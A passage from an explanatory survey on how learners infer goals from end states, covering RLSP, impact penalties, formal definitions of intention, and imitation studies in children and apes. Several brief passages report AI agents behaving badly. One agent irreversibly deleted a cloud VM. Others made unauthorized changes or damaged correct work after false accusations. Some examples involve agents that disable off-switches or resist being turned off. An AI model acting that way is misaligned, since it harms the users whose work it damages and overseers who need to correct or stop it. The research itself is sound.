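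In the apple test, the robot had no instructions and found two apples in a basket near some trees. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, so the robot picked more. The two penalties gave the robot no reason to pick any. Shah and colleagues doubt that inferring tasks this way is always desirable, because a robot might carry out the inferred task instead of the one it was given.

In the battery test, the train needs a new battery every so often, and Alice has used one of her two batteries to keep it going. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run and also that she did not want batteries. It could hardly separate these preferences because powering the train used up the battery. Alice presumably tolerated losing the battery as a by-product, but RLSP partly treated the loss as something she wanted. This did no harm in the test, where the only use for a battery was to power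 the train. If there were a dustbin, a robot with the same reward might throw the batteries away.

These results assume that the robot knows where Alice started. When Shah and colleagues instead treated every starting point as equally likely, the robot avoided breaking the far-away vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she cared about it. The robot reached this safe conclusion even though Alice had actually started elsewhere.

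The robot must also assume how many steps Alice has already taken, T. If it assumes only one or two, almost any goal fits and it learns little. If T is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, since a vase that is intact after 100 steps is stronger evidence than one that is intact after ten. But it undervalues the apples, because someone who wanted them would have picked more than two in that time.

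### Simulating the past with learned models

RLSP sums over every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the sum with samples. One neural network guesses which action led to a given state, and another guesses which state came before it. Together they let the learner simulate backwards from the observed state. From the earliest state it reaches, the learner then simulates forwards, acting as someone with the current weights would. The weights change in proportion to

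average features of the backward runs − average features of the forward runs.

If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward runs break it but the backward runs do not, so the weight on broken vases falls. The weights stop changing when the two sets of runs match. Another network learns the features, which a person had to write by hand in the original method.

They tested this deep version on simulated bodies. In the table, each learner received a single state from a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the action taken in that state and the next state. The "resemblance" method rewarded the learner for having features like those of the observed state, without accounting for how that state came about.

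| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Half-Cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The scores are averages of three runs that often differed widely, so only the large gaps are meaningful. Even so, the resemblance method, which is the closest of these methods to outcome-based inference, did surprisingly well. A state in these simulations includes speeds as well as positions, so a single state of a running cheetah contains most of the information about running.

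The resemblance method did badly where the history of the state mattered. It could not make the cheetah balance on its front leg, a trick that deep RLSP learned fairly well from one state. In the battery test, it inferred that batteries should not be used up, because the observed state still contained one. It also failed to protect the vase, but only because the feature counted broken vases and the observed state had none. Lindner and colleagues think that counting unbroken vases would probably have fixed this.

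When the researchers gave Deep RLSP the original features, it behaved like the original RLSP in all the grid worlds, so it learned nothing about the far-away vase. Lindner and colleagues count this as the right answer, whereas the 2019 paper counted the broken vase as a failure. These judgments are compatible because the robot was right to infer nothing about the vase, but it should still avoid breaking a vase it knows nothing about.

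The deep version also needs an accurate simulator and can reconstruct only about ten past steps. Its results got worse with pasts of up to 30 steps, probably because errors in the backward simulation accumulated. Ten steps are enough to work out how a cheetah got onto one leg, but most human projects take far more.

### Skill that looks like care

Both versions of RLSP infer goals from an end state alone, but like the cookie-crumb model, they simulate the demonstrator's planning and rely on knowledge of what every action does. A capability gap can therefore make their inferences wrong.

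Suppose a skater crosses a room full of vases 30 times without breaking any. The observer, a poor skater, thinks that someone who did not care about vases would break a vase on 20 per cent of crossings, and someone who did care on 2 per cent. The chance of 30 clean crossings is then 0.8³⁰ (about 0.001) for a skater who does not care and 0.98³⁰ (about 0.55) for one who does. The observer concludes, with a likelihood ratio of about 440 to 1, that the skater cares about vases.

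A good skater avoids vases even without caring about them, since hitting one could mean a fall. If the skater would hit a vase in 1 per cent of crossings with or without caring, the intact vases are no evidence of whether the skater cares. A chalk drawing on the floor would be a better test, because skating over it ruins it but doesn't slow anyone down.

This mistake often does little harm, since it leads the learner to protect something that did not need protecting. The opposite mistake can be much worse. Suppose a surgeon works hard to spare a nerve, but the learner believes the nerve is nowhere near the operation. The learner assumes the nerve would have survived anyway, and so infers nothing from its survival about what the surgeon wanted. If the learner then operates by a different route, it has no reason to watch for the nerve.

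Jeon and colleagues instead apply their formula for choices to the end state itself, and score each state by the average reward of all the pasts that end in it. The observer doesn't need to simulate how the person chose each step, but must still know which pasts are possible. Because the average gives sensible and absurd pasts the same weight, it ignores how much trouble each end state would have taken to bring about. The method would presumably credit Alice with sparing the far-away vase as readily as the near one. That would protect the vase, but the same reasoning would credit her with sparing everything she never went near.

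People also want some things that no person brought about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. RLSP would not infer that they want it. Conversely, people put up with states they dislike. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot would be wrong to infer from the mess that he prefers a messy room.

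### Penalizing change instead

A learner can also try to avoid side effects without inferring what the demonstrator cared about. An impact penalty lowers the learner's reward for changing the world:

reward = task reward − β × d(current state, comparison state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from the comparison state and β sets the weight of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the β of Boltzmann rationality). The penalty requires no model of the demonstrator, so an opaque plan does not affect it.

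Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the change by the options it removes. If R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, relative reachability is

d = average over all states s of max(R(comparison; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose a robot can reach every square of a room that contains some vases, and only breaking a vase is irreversible. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, namely those in which it is intact, so d is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives 0.999. This improves on a simpler measure that gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible change, whether to one vase or a hundred. But breaking the tenth vase adds only 0.001, so the penalty does little to deter a robot that has already broken nine from breaking another.

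The choice of comparison state also matters. If side effects are measured against the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish off the belt so that the sushi isn't eaten.

If the comparison state is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may also undo its own useful work. For example, an agent might earn a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to remove that deviation.

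The usual remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, which avoids both problems but has its own faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Because the comparison is with a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards, so the penalty gives it no reason to do so.

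Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with attainable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, with the sum running over the extra reward functions i.

The extra functions can be random. In the grid worlds, as few as five were enough, presumably because most goals become harder to achieve when a crate gets stuck in a corner. The full method passed five tests, which covered damage to objects and people, interference, putting back a rescued vase, and disabling an off-switch. Relative reachability failed the last two when it used the never-acted comparison. It penalizes only lost options, and an agent that avoids being switched off loses none. Turner and colleagues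 expect relative reachability to pass all five with their design choices.

Penalties work badly when the task requires change. Suppose breaking a vase would save the robot a detour worth 0.1, and making an omelette is worth 1 but requires breaking an egg. If each breakage gives a d of 0.5, β must be above 0.2 to protect the vase and below 2 to allow the omelette. Any value in between works, but only because someone told the robot what the omelette is worth. In the harder battery test, nobody had told the robot that the train should keep running, so no value of β could make it use a battery. Attainable utility preservation would probably have failed there too, because it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, but Shah and colleagues did not test it in their worlds.

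A learner could waive the penalty for any change the demonstrator made every time. The apprentice could then make the drug without penalty, but could also heat the river, since the river was warm after every batch. To exempt the drug but not the heat, the learner would have to know which changes the demonstrator wanted.

Penalties can also become harder to use as the learner gets more capable. In many environments, small actions have large, hard-to-predict consequences, such as changes in the weather. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out that an agent able to predict these consequences in detail would be penalized for nearly every action and might do nothing. Lowering the penalty weight β lets the agent act, but also lets it cause real harm, unless the measure of change can distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary shift in the wind.

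Another limitation is that the agent protects its own options. A robot that locks a gate and keeps the key can still go through, so its own options hardly change, but everyone else is shut out. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection to attainable utility preservation and a related method. It puts the people affected first, letting the agent pursue its own objective only within limits set by harm to them.

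### Side effects of capable agents

Impact penalties have rarely been used outside small test worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that they cannot yet be used to regulate advanced agents, because the observer must see the full state of the environment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares the agent's action with doing nothing for one step.

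Language models have begun to act in systems where mistakes can do serious harm. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gave models access to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on the side effects of such agents has measured them in evaluations. It instead trained small models on examples of what not to do. None of the trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear.

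Agents can also fail to treat the current state of work as evidence of what somebody wanted. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that when a user falsely accused agents of a mistake in correct work, they damaged the work in up to 60 per cent of runs. Weaker models tended to admit to the supposed mistake and then make the change, while stronger models often found evidence in the files that the work was right and damaged it anyway. RLSP assumes that the existing state reflects someone's effort, but these agents gave more weight to a single complaint.

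In a smaller set of 115 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested an instruction to confirm changes with the user before making them. The instruction reduced the rate of unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Showing a preview of each change lowered success rates less, but clearly reduced unauthorized changes in only one model.

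## Whether the means mattered to the demonstrator

Suppose two chemists make the same drug, which requires a rare catalyst, and both buy the catalyst from a dealer. If the price had been too high, one would have stolen it and the other would have given up on the drug. Their end states are identical, including the amount the dealer was paid. But an apprentice who cannot afford the catalyst can get the same result only by stealing it, as only one of the chemists would have done.

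### The guest and the best chair

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) argued that people may care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it, as well as about its result. In his example, a guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable and would be delighted if the host insisted they take it, but won't rush to take it themselves. Sen calls the result, that the guest sits in the best chair, the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes the process, so taking the chair and accepting it from the host have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

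An observer who records only where people end up sitting will misread a guest who likes comfort but dislikes taking the best chair on offer. Suppose there are three chairs and the guest takes the second most comfortable. At the next party the host has put the best chair away, so the second chair is now the best, and the guest takes the third. The first choice suggests that the guest prefers the second chair to the third, and the next choice suggests the opposite. No ranking of the chairs fits both choices, but a simple ranking of comprehensive outcomes does, because it also takes into account whether the guest took the best chair available. Sen concludes that a theory of maximizing behaviour can accommodate such people, but only if it gives up some of the regularities that standard models assume.

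The observer can infer from the contradiction that something besides the chair matters, provided the observer knows which chairs were free each time. If the best chair is there at every party, no contradiction appears. The observer will then conclude that the guest likes the second chair best, and a helpful robot would fetch the wrong chair.

Sen points out that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. A guest who cannot decide between two chairs still has to sit somewhere, so a single result may not reflect any preference.

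### What an agent intends

To learn from a demonstrator's means, an observer has to separate what the demonstrator did on purpose from what just happened along the way. Philosophers and computer scientists treat this as a question about intention. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), they have not agreed on a formal definition of intention, and one well-known textbook calls the attempt to define it "the road to hell".

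*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) starts from a simple test. An agent takes action *a*, which causes some outcome. If another action *a′* would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome, then the agent intends that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows it will burn.

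Under this definition, means count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. The robot intends to get the beans because it would skip that step if they were certain to arrive by themselves. The definition excludes side effects, even nearly certain ones. Lawyers sometimes count these as intended, under the name "indirect intent", such as the deaths of the passengers when someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it.

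The most common result need not be the intended one. Ward and colleagues describe a surgical robot whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with it. The robot operates to save the patient and does not intend the death that usually follows. An observer who only counted results would wrongly infer that the robot intends death, unless they also compared those results with what happens without surgery and saw that operating makes survival more likely.

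Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. The full definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes, Y, that satisfies

value of π ≤ value of π′ with Y fixed as π would leave it,

where π is the policy the agent follows and π′ is an alternative. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the inequality. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax bill. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 7, so giving is worth 12 − 7 = 5. If one benefit were certain anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4. If two were certain, it would be worth 8. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, and Alice intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but no minimal set includes it, so she does not intend that.

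*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) explains why logicians have found side effects difficult. Many logics of intention treat outcomes as interchangeable if the agent knows that each occurs exactly when the other does. If Bob were certain that the garage and the car would burn together or not at all, such a logic would imply that he intends both. Ward and colleagues avoid this by defining intention using a hypothetical case in which one outcome is guaranteed without the other. To test the difference, an observer has to actually separate the outcomes, for example by moving the car.

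All these comparisons use the agent's own beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the result he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it that way. An observer who knew only that Louis wanted his uncle dead and that his car killed the uncle would naturally infer that Louis killed him deliberately.

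### The alternatives an observer has to know

Ward and colleagues built on an earlier definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Both definitions compare the agent's choice with a reference set of alternative actions, and the result can depend on which alternatives are in the set.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. This person assigns a value of 10 to each life saved, −1 to the trouble of any rescue, and −10.5 to ruining a pair of new shoes, which happens only if they save Tom and Jim. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so the person saves George. The person intends only to save George when the alternative is doing nothing, but also intends to keep the shoes clean when the alternative is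 saving Tom and Jim.

The same reasoning applies to the two chemists. Suppose the drug is worth 10 to each of them and the catalyst costs 4. Both count the risk of arrest for stealing it as a loss of 5, and the honest chemist counts the theft itself as a further loss of 20.

| Option | Value to the honest chemist | Value to the other chemist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the catalyst | 6 | 6 |
| Steal it | −15 | 5 |
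| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

An observer who compares buying only with doing nothing will find that both chemists intend to get the drug, but won't be able to tell them apart. To do that, the observer has to add theft to the reference set. Without the risk of arrest, stealing would still be worth −10 to the honest chemist, who therefore intends to avoid the theft as well as arrest. It would be worth 10 to the other chemist, who intends to avoid only arrest.

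Comparing a choice with every possible alternative can give the wrong answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, and another supports two schools and five clinics. Each has an overhead of 1, so Daniel picks the first, which is worth 8. If the five schools were certain anyway, he would switch to the second programme, then worth 9. If the four clinics were certain, he would not switch. The definition therefore implies that he intends to support only schools. If the observer compares his choice only with doing nothing, the definition gives the sensible answer that he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right reference set.

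The answer also depends on how the observer describes the events. In one version of the trolley problem, someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if the observer treats them as separate events, but intends the death too if the observer treats them as one event. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second description is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. So even a complete recording of the route would not be enough to determine which parts of it the demonstrator intended.

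The two definitions differ in how they get from intending to affect something to intending a particular result. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the intended result is the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object that a recommendation algorithm's best possible result might be that the user falls asleep with the app still playing. The algorithm cannot make this happen, yet under the earlier definition it is the only result the algorithm intends. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent believes its choice makes a difference. This matters to an observer who infers goals from outcomes, because a demonstrator's most impressive results may be the ones that owe the most to luck.

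### What outsiders can test

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition that requires no access to the agent's beliefs or values. In this version, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone fixes that outcome in advance. This suits an opaque plan because the observer only has to notice that the behaviour changed, not explain the old behaviour or the new.

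Researchers have applied the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it instead, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been enough of a reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. On the original levels, both agents would finish at the coin, so an observer who saw only those results could not tell them apart.

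The behavioural and belief-based definitions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its situation and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. The observer also needs the same picture of cause and effect as the agent. Ward and colleagues show how the test can go wrong with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the researchers had changed more than the outcome they meant to fix.

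The agent must also know that the outcome is certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith without knowing that a third man, Black, would have made sure Smith died anyway. Smith's death was already certain, but the fact that Jones still acted does not show that he was indifferent to whether Smith died. An observer who secretly guarantees a result therefore learns very little from seeing no change in behaviour.

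Fixing an outcome can show that a demonstrator took a step for a reason, but not which other steps the demonstrator would have refused. To find that out, the observer has to change what the alternatives are worth. If the price of the catalyst rises from 4 to 6, buying it is worth 4 to both chemists. The honest one still buys, and the other now steals. The observer can learn of this difference without understanding chemistry, but has to know that stealing was possible and be able to see it happen. If a surgeon refuses to use a drug that the observer has never heard of, the observer cannot set up the choice that would reveal the refusal.

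### A key without a door

The behavioural test also cannot distinguish a means from a final goal. Arghal and colleagues studied a language model agent that crossed a grid and fetched a key whenever a locked door blocked its way. If the agent had started with the key, it would have skipped the detour whether it wanted the key to open the door or for its own sake. To separate these explanations, the observer has to remove the need for the key while leaving the key on the grid.

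When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the agent fetched the key in only 17 per cent of runs, far fewer than if it had valued the key as much as the goal square. With the door in place, the agent had finished every run on the goal square with the key, so an observer who had watched only those runs could reasonably have inferred that it wanted both.

The remaining 17 per cent is harder to explain. Three quarters of the agent's mistakes went towards the key, which looks like a weak desire for it, but the agent made few mistakes. On average 97.2 per cent of the moves in a run were optimal, and no run lasted more than 30 moves, so 100 runs would contain at most 84 mistakes. Even mistakes in random directions would go towards the key about half the time, because every step on such a grid takes the agent either closer to it or further away. The share would be higher if the key and the goal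 lay in opposite directions.

When two routes were equally short, the agent tended to take the one with the useless key. This suggests that it preferred the key, but only if it would otherwise have chosen each route about equally often. The agent reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on a matching grid without the key. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

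Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not fully suppress this association. The instructions may also have contributed. They told the agent to use as few steps as possible, but also explained how keys work and stressed that it must pick up the key before it could open a door. The agent may have misread this and thought it needed the key even when there was no door. If so, it fetched the key as a means to the goal, because of a false belief. Removing the explanation would help test this. If the agent still went for the key, the association from training would be a more likely cause.

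Some intermediate states are goals in their own right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a student who studies to get good grades and a job. Studying is worth −1 to her, the grades and the job are worth 10 each, and the grades lead to the job. Their definition implies that she intends to get the grades but not the job, because once the grades are certain, the job is too, and she has no reason left to study. They get the expected answer only by adding her sense of accomplishment from the grades to the model as another variable. An observer could learn more by removing the need for the intermediate state, as Arghal and colleagues did. If employers stopped looking at grades and the student still studied, the grades must have mattered to her for some other reason.

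### Putting the history into the outcome

Sen's distinction suggests that, if the process matters, the observer could include it in the outcome and infer goals about complete histories instead of final states. "The chemist has the drug and bought the catalyst" and "the chemist has the drug and stole the catalyst" would then be different outcomes.

The trouble is that some goal about histories fits any behaviour at all. Suppose the demonstrator follows a fixed policy π, which picks one action in every situation. For each complete history h, define

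u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would pick, and 0 otherwise.

The policy π always scores 1, the maximum, so it is optimal for u whatever it does. McGregor and colleagues had to attribute strange beliefs to a system to make arbitrary behaviour optimal, but a goal about histories does this even if all the system's beliefs are true. The goal is useless to a learner who needs a different route, because any departure from the demonstrator's actions counts as complete failure.

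The observer therefore has to decide which parts of the history mattered to the chemist. Repeated demonstrations help much more with steps the chemist took than with steps the chemist never took. If the chemist pays in cash for some batches and by card for others, and is content with both, the method of payment is not part of the goal. But in 40 batches the chemist has never stolen the catalyst or carried it home on a bus. The record is the same for both, even though the chemist may have refused to steal and just had no use for the bus.

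The observer needs to know how often the missing step would have been worth taking to tell a refusal from a lack of opportunity. Similarly, an intact vase is evidence of care only if Alice might otherwise have walked through it. If a chemist with no objection to theft would have stolen the catalyst for one batch in ten, the clean record favours a refusal to steal by about 68 to 1. If buying was always the better option, the record favours neither explanation.

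But how often theft would have been the chemist's best option depends on what else the chemist could have done and how good each alternative was. To estimate this, the observer needs a model of the chemist's planning, which is missing when the plan is opaque. A less skilled observer may think theft would often have been tempting, when a skilled chemist always had a better legal source. The observer will then mistake the chemist's skill for principle, as with the skater who avoided the vases.

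The scoring methods that need no planning model do not solve the problem, because they use no information about whether the chemist cared how the drug was made. Suppose that 5 per cent of the randomly generated histories that produce the drug involve theft. The size principle then favours "make the drug without stealing" over "make the drug" by a factor of 1/0.95 for each batch, or about 8 to 1 after 40 batches. If 5 per cent involve a bus, it favours "make the drug without taking a bus" by the same amount. A preference for short descriptions works against both conditions, and if each takes more than about 3 extra bits to state, the observer will drop both.

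### Forbidden acts and separately learned limits

An observer can avoid part of this problem by inferring the goal from the demonstrator's results and taking the limits on means from another source. The simplest is a short list of forbidden acts, such as stealing, lying and injuring people. A list requires no model of the demonstrator, so it works just as well when the plan is opaque. It would stop the apprentice from stealing the catalyst even after learning from the unscrupulous chemist. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, an explicit prohibition prevented most of the attacks, though not all, so a rule can work even when the learner does not infer on its own that an act is off limits.

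A list of prohibitions covers only what its writers thought of. An apprentice who may not steal the catalyst might borrow it under a false name or pressure a supplier into giving it away. Each new prohibition leaves other gaps, and a more capable learner will find more of them. Broad wording closes some gaps but can rule out the task itself, since a ban on injuring people would stop a surgeon from operating. The writers also have to decide how to describe an act, which can determine whether a rule forbids it. In the loop version of the trolley problem, a rule against intending anyone's death permits pulling the lever under one description and forbids it under the other.

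The observer could instead learn the limits from evidence, for example by watching the demonstrator in situations simple enough to understand. If a shop assistant gives the chemist too much change, anyone can see that keeping it would be easy and profitable. If the chemist returns the extra money on several occasions, the observer learns something about the chemist's attitude to other people's property without having to understand any chemistry. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues similarly gave a robot its main goal and had it infer only the rule about recharging while wet, though their method needed a good map of the robot's world.

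This approach assumes that the hard task has the same limits as the easy ones, which is often false. A surgeon who would never cut a stranger in the street will cut a consenting patient in the operating theatre, and a learner needs to know which feature makes the cutting acceptable. Observers can also learn limits from people whose plans they understand better, but those people may have different scruples from the demonstrator, or may never have faced the options that arise in more advanced work.

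Even a correctly identified limit may not be absolute. The honest chemist in the table counts a theft as a loss of 20 and the risk of arrest as a loss of 5. If the catalyst were not for sale, this chemist would give up a drug worth 10 but would steal to make one worth 30, perhaps because it would save a life. An apprentice cannot learn where that threshold lies by watching the chemist hand back small change. If the apprentice treats the limit as absolute, they will sometimes give up when the chemist would have gone ahead. Treating theft as a loss to be weighed against the drug's value requires an estimate of that loss, and an apprentice who puts it at 2 instead of 20 will steal the catalyst for the drug worth 10.

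## When to copy the result and when to copy the actions

An apprentice who cannot tell which of the chemist's habits matter could copy all of them. The apprentice would then buy the catalyst without having to know why the chemist did, but would also copy useless habits and get stuck at the first step that only the chemist can perform. Psychologists have studied how children and apes choose between copying the actions and copying the result.

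Imitation, emulation and goal emulation are easiest to tell apart when a demonstration goes wrong. Suppose a cook cracks an egg on the rim of a bowl, but the egg lands on the floor. An imitator copies the cook's actions, cracking an egg on the rim in the same way. An emulator reproduces the result by any method, so it puts an egg on the floor. A goal emulator does what the cook was attempting and gets an egg into the bowl. When the demonstrator succeeds, emulation and goal emulation produce the same result. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, note that researchers use "imitation" in several senses, some of which require the copier to understand the goal.

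### The puzzle box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 children aged three and four. Their puzzle box had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a door. The reward was at the bottom of a tube that started at the front hole. The top hole was useless because a barrier inside the box stopped a tool inserted there from reaching the tube.

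A human demonstrator hit the bolt, removed it and poked the tool into the top hole. The demonstrator then opened the door and used the tool to pull the reward out through the front. Each participant used an opaque and a clear version of the box, and saw three demonstrations before the first attempt with each. Participants could see the tool hit a barrier only in the clear box. The table gives the median share of each participant's tool insertions that went into the useless top hole.

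| Participants | Opaque box | Clear box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box put the tool into the useless top hole more often than into the useful one, and almost stopped using the top hole once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole, even after moving on to the opaque box. In separate tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could touch food over one that could not, and usually avoided food behind a transparent barrier. They evidently knew enough to recognize a useless step when they could see its effect.

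The children copied the useless step with both boxes, even though Horner and Whiten had tried to remove any pressure to please the demonstrator. The demonstrator told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward (a sticker), then left the room.

Carpenter and Call object that the chimpanzees may have poked the top hole of the opaque box only because the demonstrator had drawn their attention to it, in which case they were not really imitating. But the chimpanzees still dropped the step when they could see that it did nothing, and that finding is more important here. With only six chimpanzees in each group, the percentages are uncertain.

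The opaque box shows a weakness in judging by results. The goal was obvious with either box, since the demonstrator got the reward every time. But with the opaque box, the chimpanzees did not know how to get the reward, and they could not learn this from the result alone. Suppose the reward is worth 10, poking the top hole takes effort worth 0.2, and the learner has only one attempt. Leaving out the poke is worthwhile only if the chance that it matters is below 2 per cent. A learner who has no idea what is inside the box can hardly be that confident that the poke is unnecessary.

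When a demonstrator knows much more than the observer, the observer cannot tell how each step works. This makes the demonstrator's actions poor evidence about the goal but more valuable as instructions. The observer can therefore infer the goal from the results and still copy the actions to reach it.

### Copying steps that look useless

Psychologists call the children's behaviour with the clear box over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that later studies found it in adults and in different cultures, but not in other primates. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) also finds no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant, although chimpanzees that cannot see how a device works copy about as much as children do.

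Children may copy useless steps because they mistake them for necessary ones. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, found that children often could not avoid copying an adult's irrelevant actions, even under time pressure or after a direct warning. They concluded that watching the adult had distorted the children's beliefs about how the object worked. But *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) found over-imitation with familiar objects, where such mistakes are unlikely. Sixty-two per cent of children copied at least one unnecessary action, and children who copied an action later rated it as sillier than did children who had not copied it. Confusion about causes may explain copying with an unfamiliar device, but these children seem to have had a social reason.

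*Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) reports over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, so they were not necessarily trying to please an experimenter. It also describes a theory that people first copy everything and later use experience to drop what they don't need.

Sometimes the action itself is the goal. Bowing to greet a stranger leaves no lasting change in the world, so an observer who recorded only end states would see nothing to copy. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) describes faithful copying as a quick way to learn customs and rituals, which are hard to work out through individual practice.

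Children appear to look for a result first and to treat the movement as the goal when they find none. In an experiment that Carpenter and Call describe, an adult touched a table in two places, with arms either crossed or straight. When there were dots on the table, three- to six-year-olds touched the dots but often held their arms differently. When there were no dots, they usually copied the arm position as well.

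### Results without actions

To find out what a result can teach by itself, researchers have to show it without the actions that produced it. Carpenter and Call describe a 2005 experiment they helped run, in which chimpanzees and children watched a demonstrator open a tube with food inside, watched a demonstrator try and fail to open it, or found the tube already open. The tube could be opened in the middle or at the ends. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results, while the children often reproduced the actions. After seeing a failed attempt, the chimpanzees tried a different action. They may have understood what the demonstrator wanted, or only learned that the tube did not open that way.

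Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Push or pull*, gave apes and young children a box with a door that opened in either direction. Some watched a demonstrator push or pull the door, and others saw a "ghost" condition, in which the door opened with nobody touching it. Neither display affected which way the apes opened the door. The demonstrator's actions influenced 18-month-olds, and both the actions and the door's own movement influenced 24-month-olds. This is weak evidence that apes cannot learn from results, because most of them opened the box without any demonstration and so had little to learn.

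Other ghost studies gave mixed results. *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning* reported that all eight chimpanzees and all eight children succeeded at least once with a sliding-door box after a ghost demonstration, while none of eight squirrel monkeys did. *Observational learning of tool use in children* found that children did worse on a harder tool-use task after ghost demonstrations than after watching a person. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (2010), Tennie, Call and Tomasello suggest that ghost conditions remove more than the actions, since an object that moves by itself also gives no sign that anyone has a goal.

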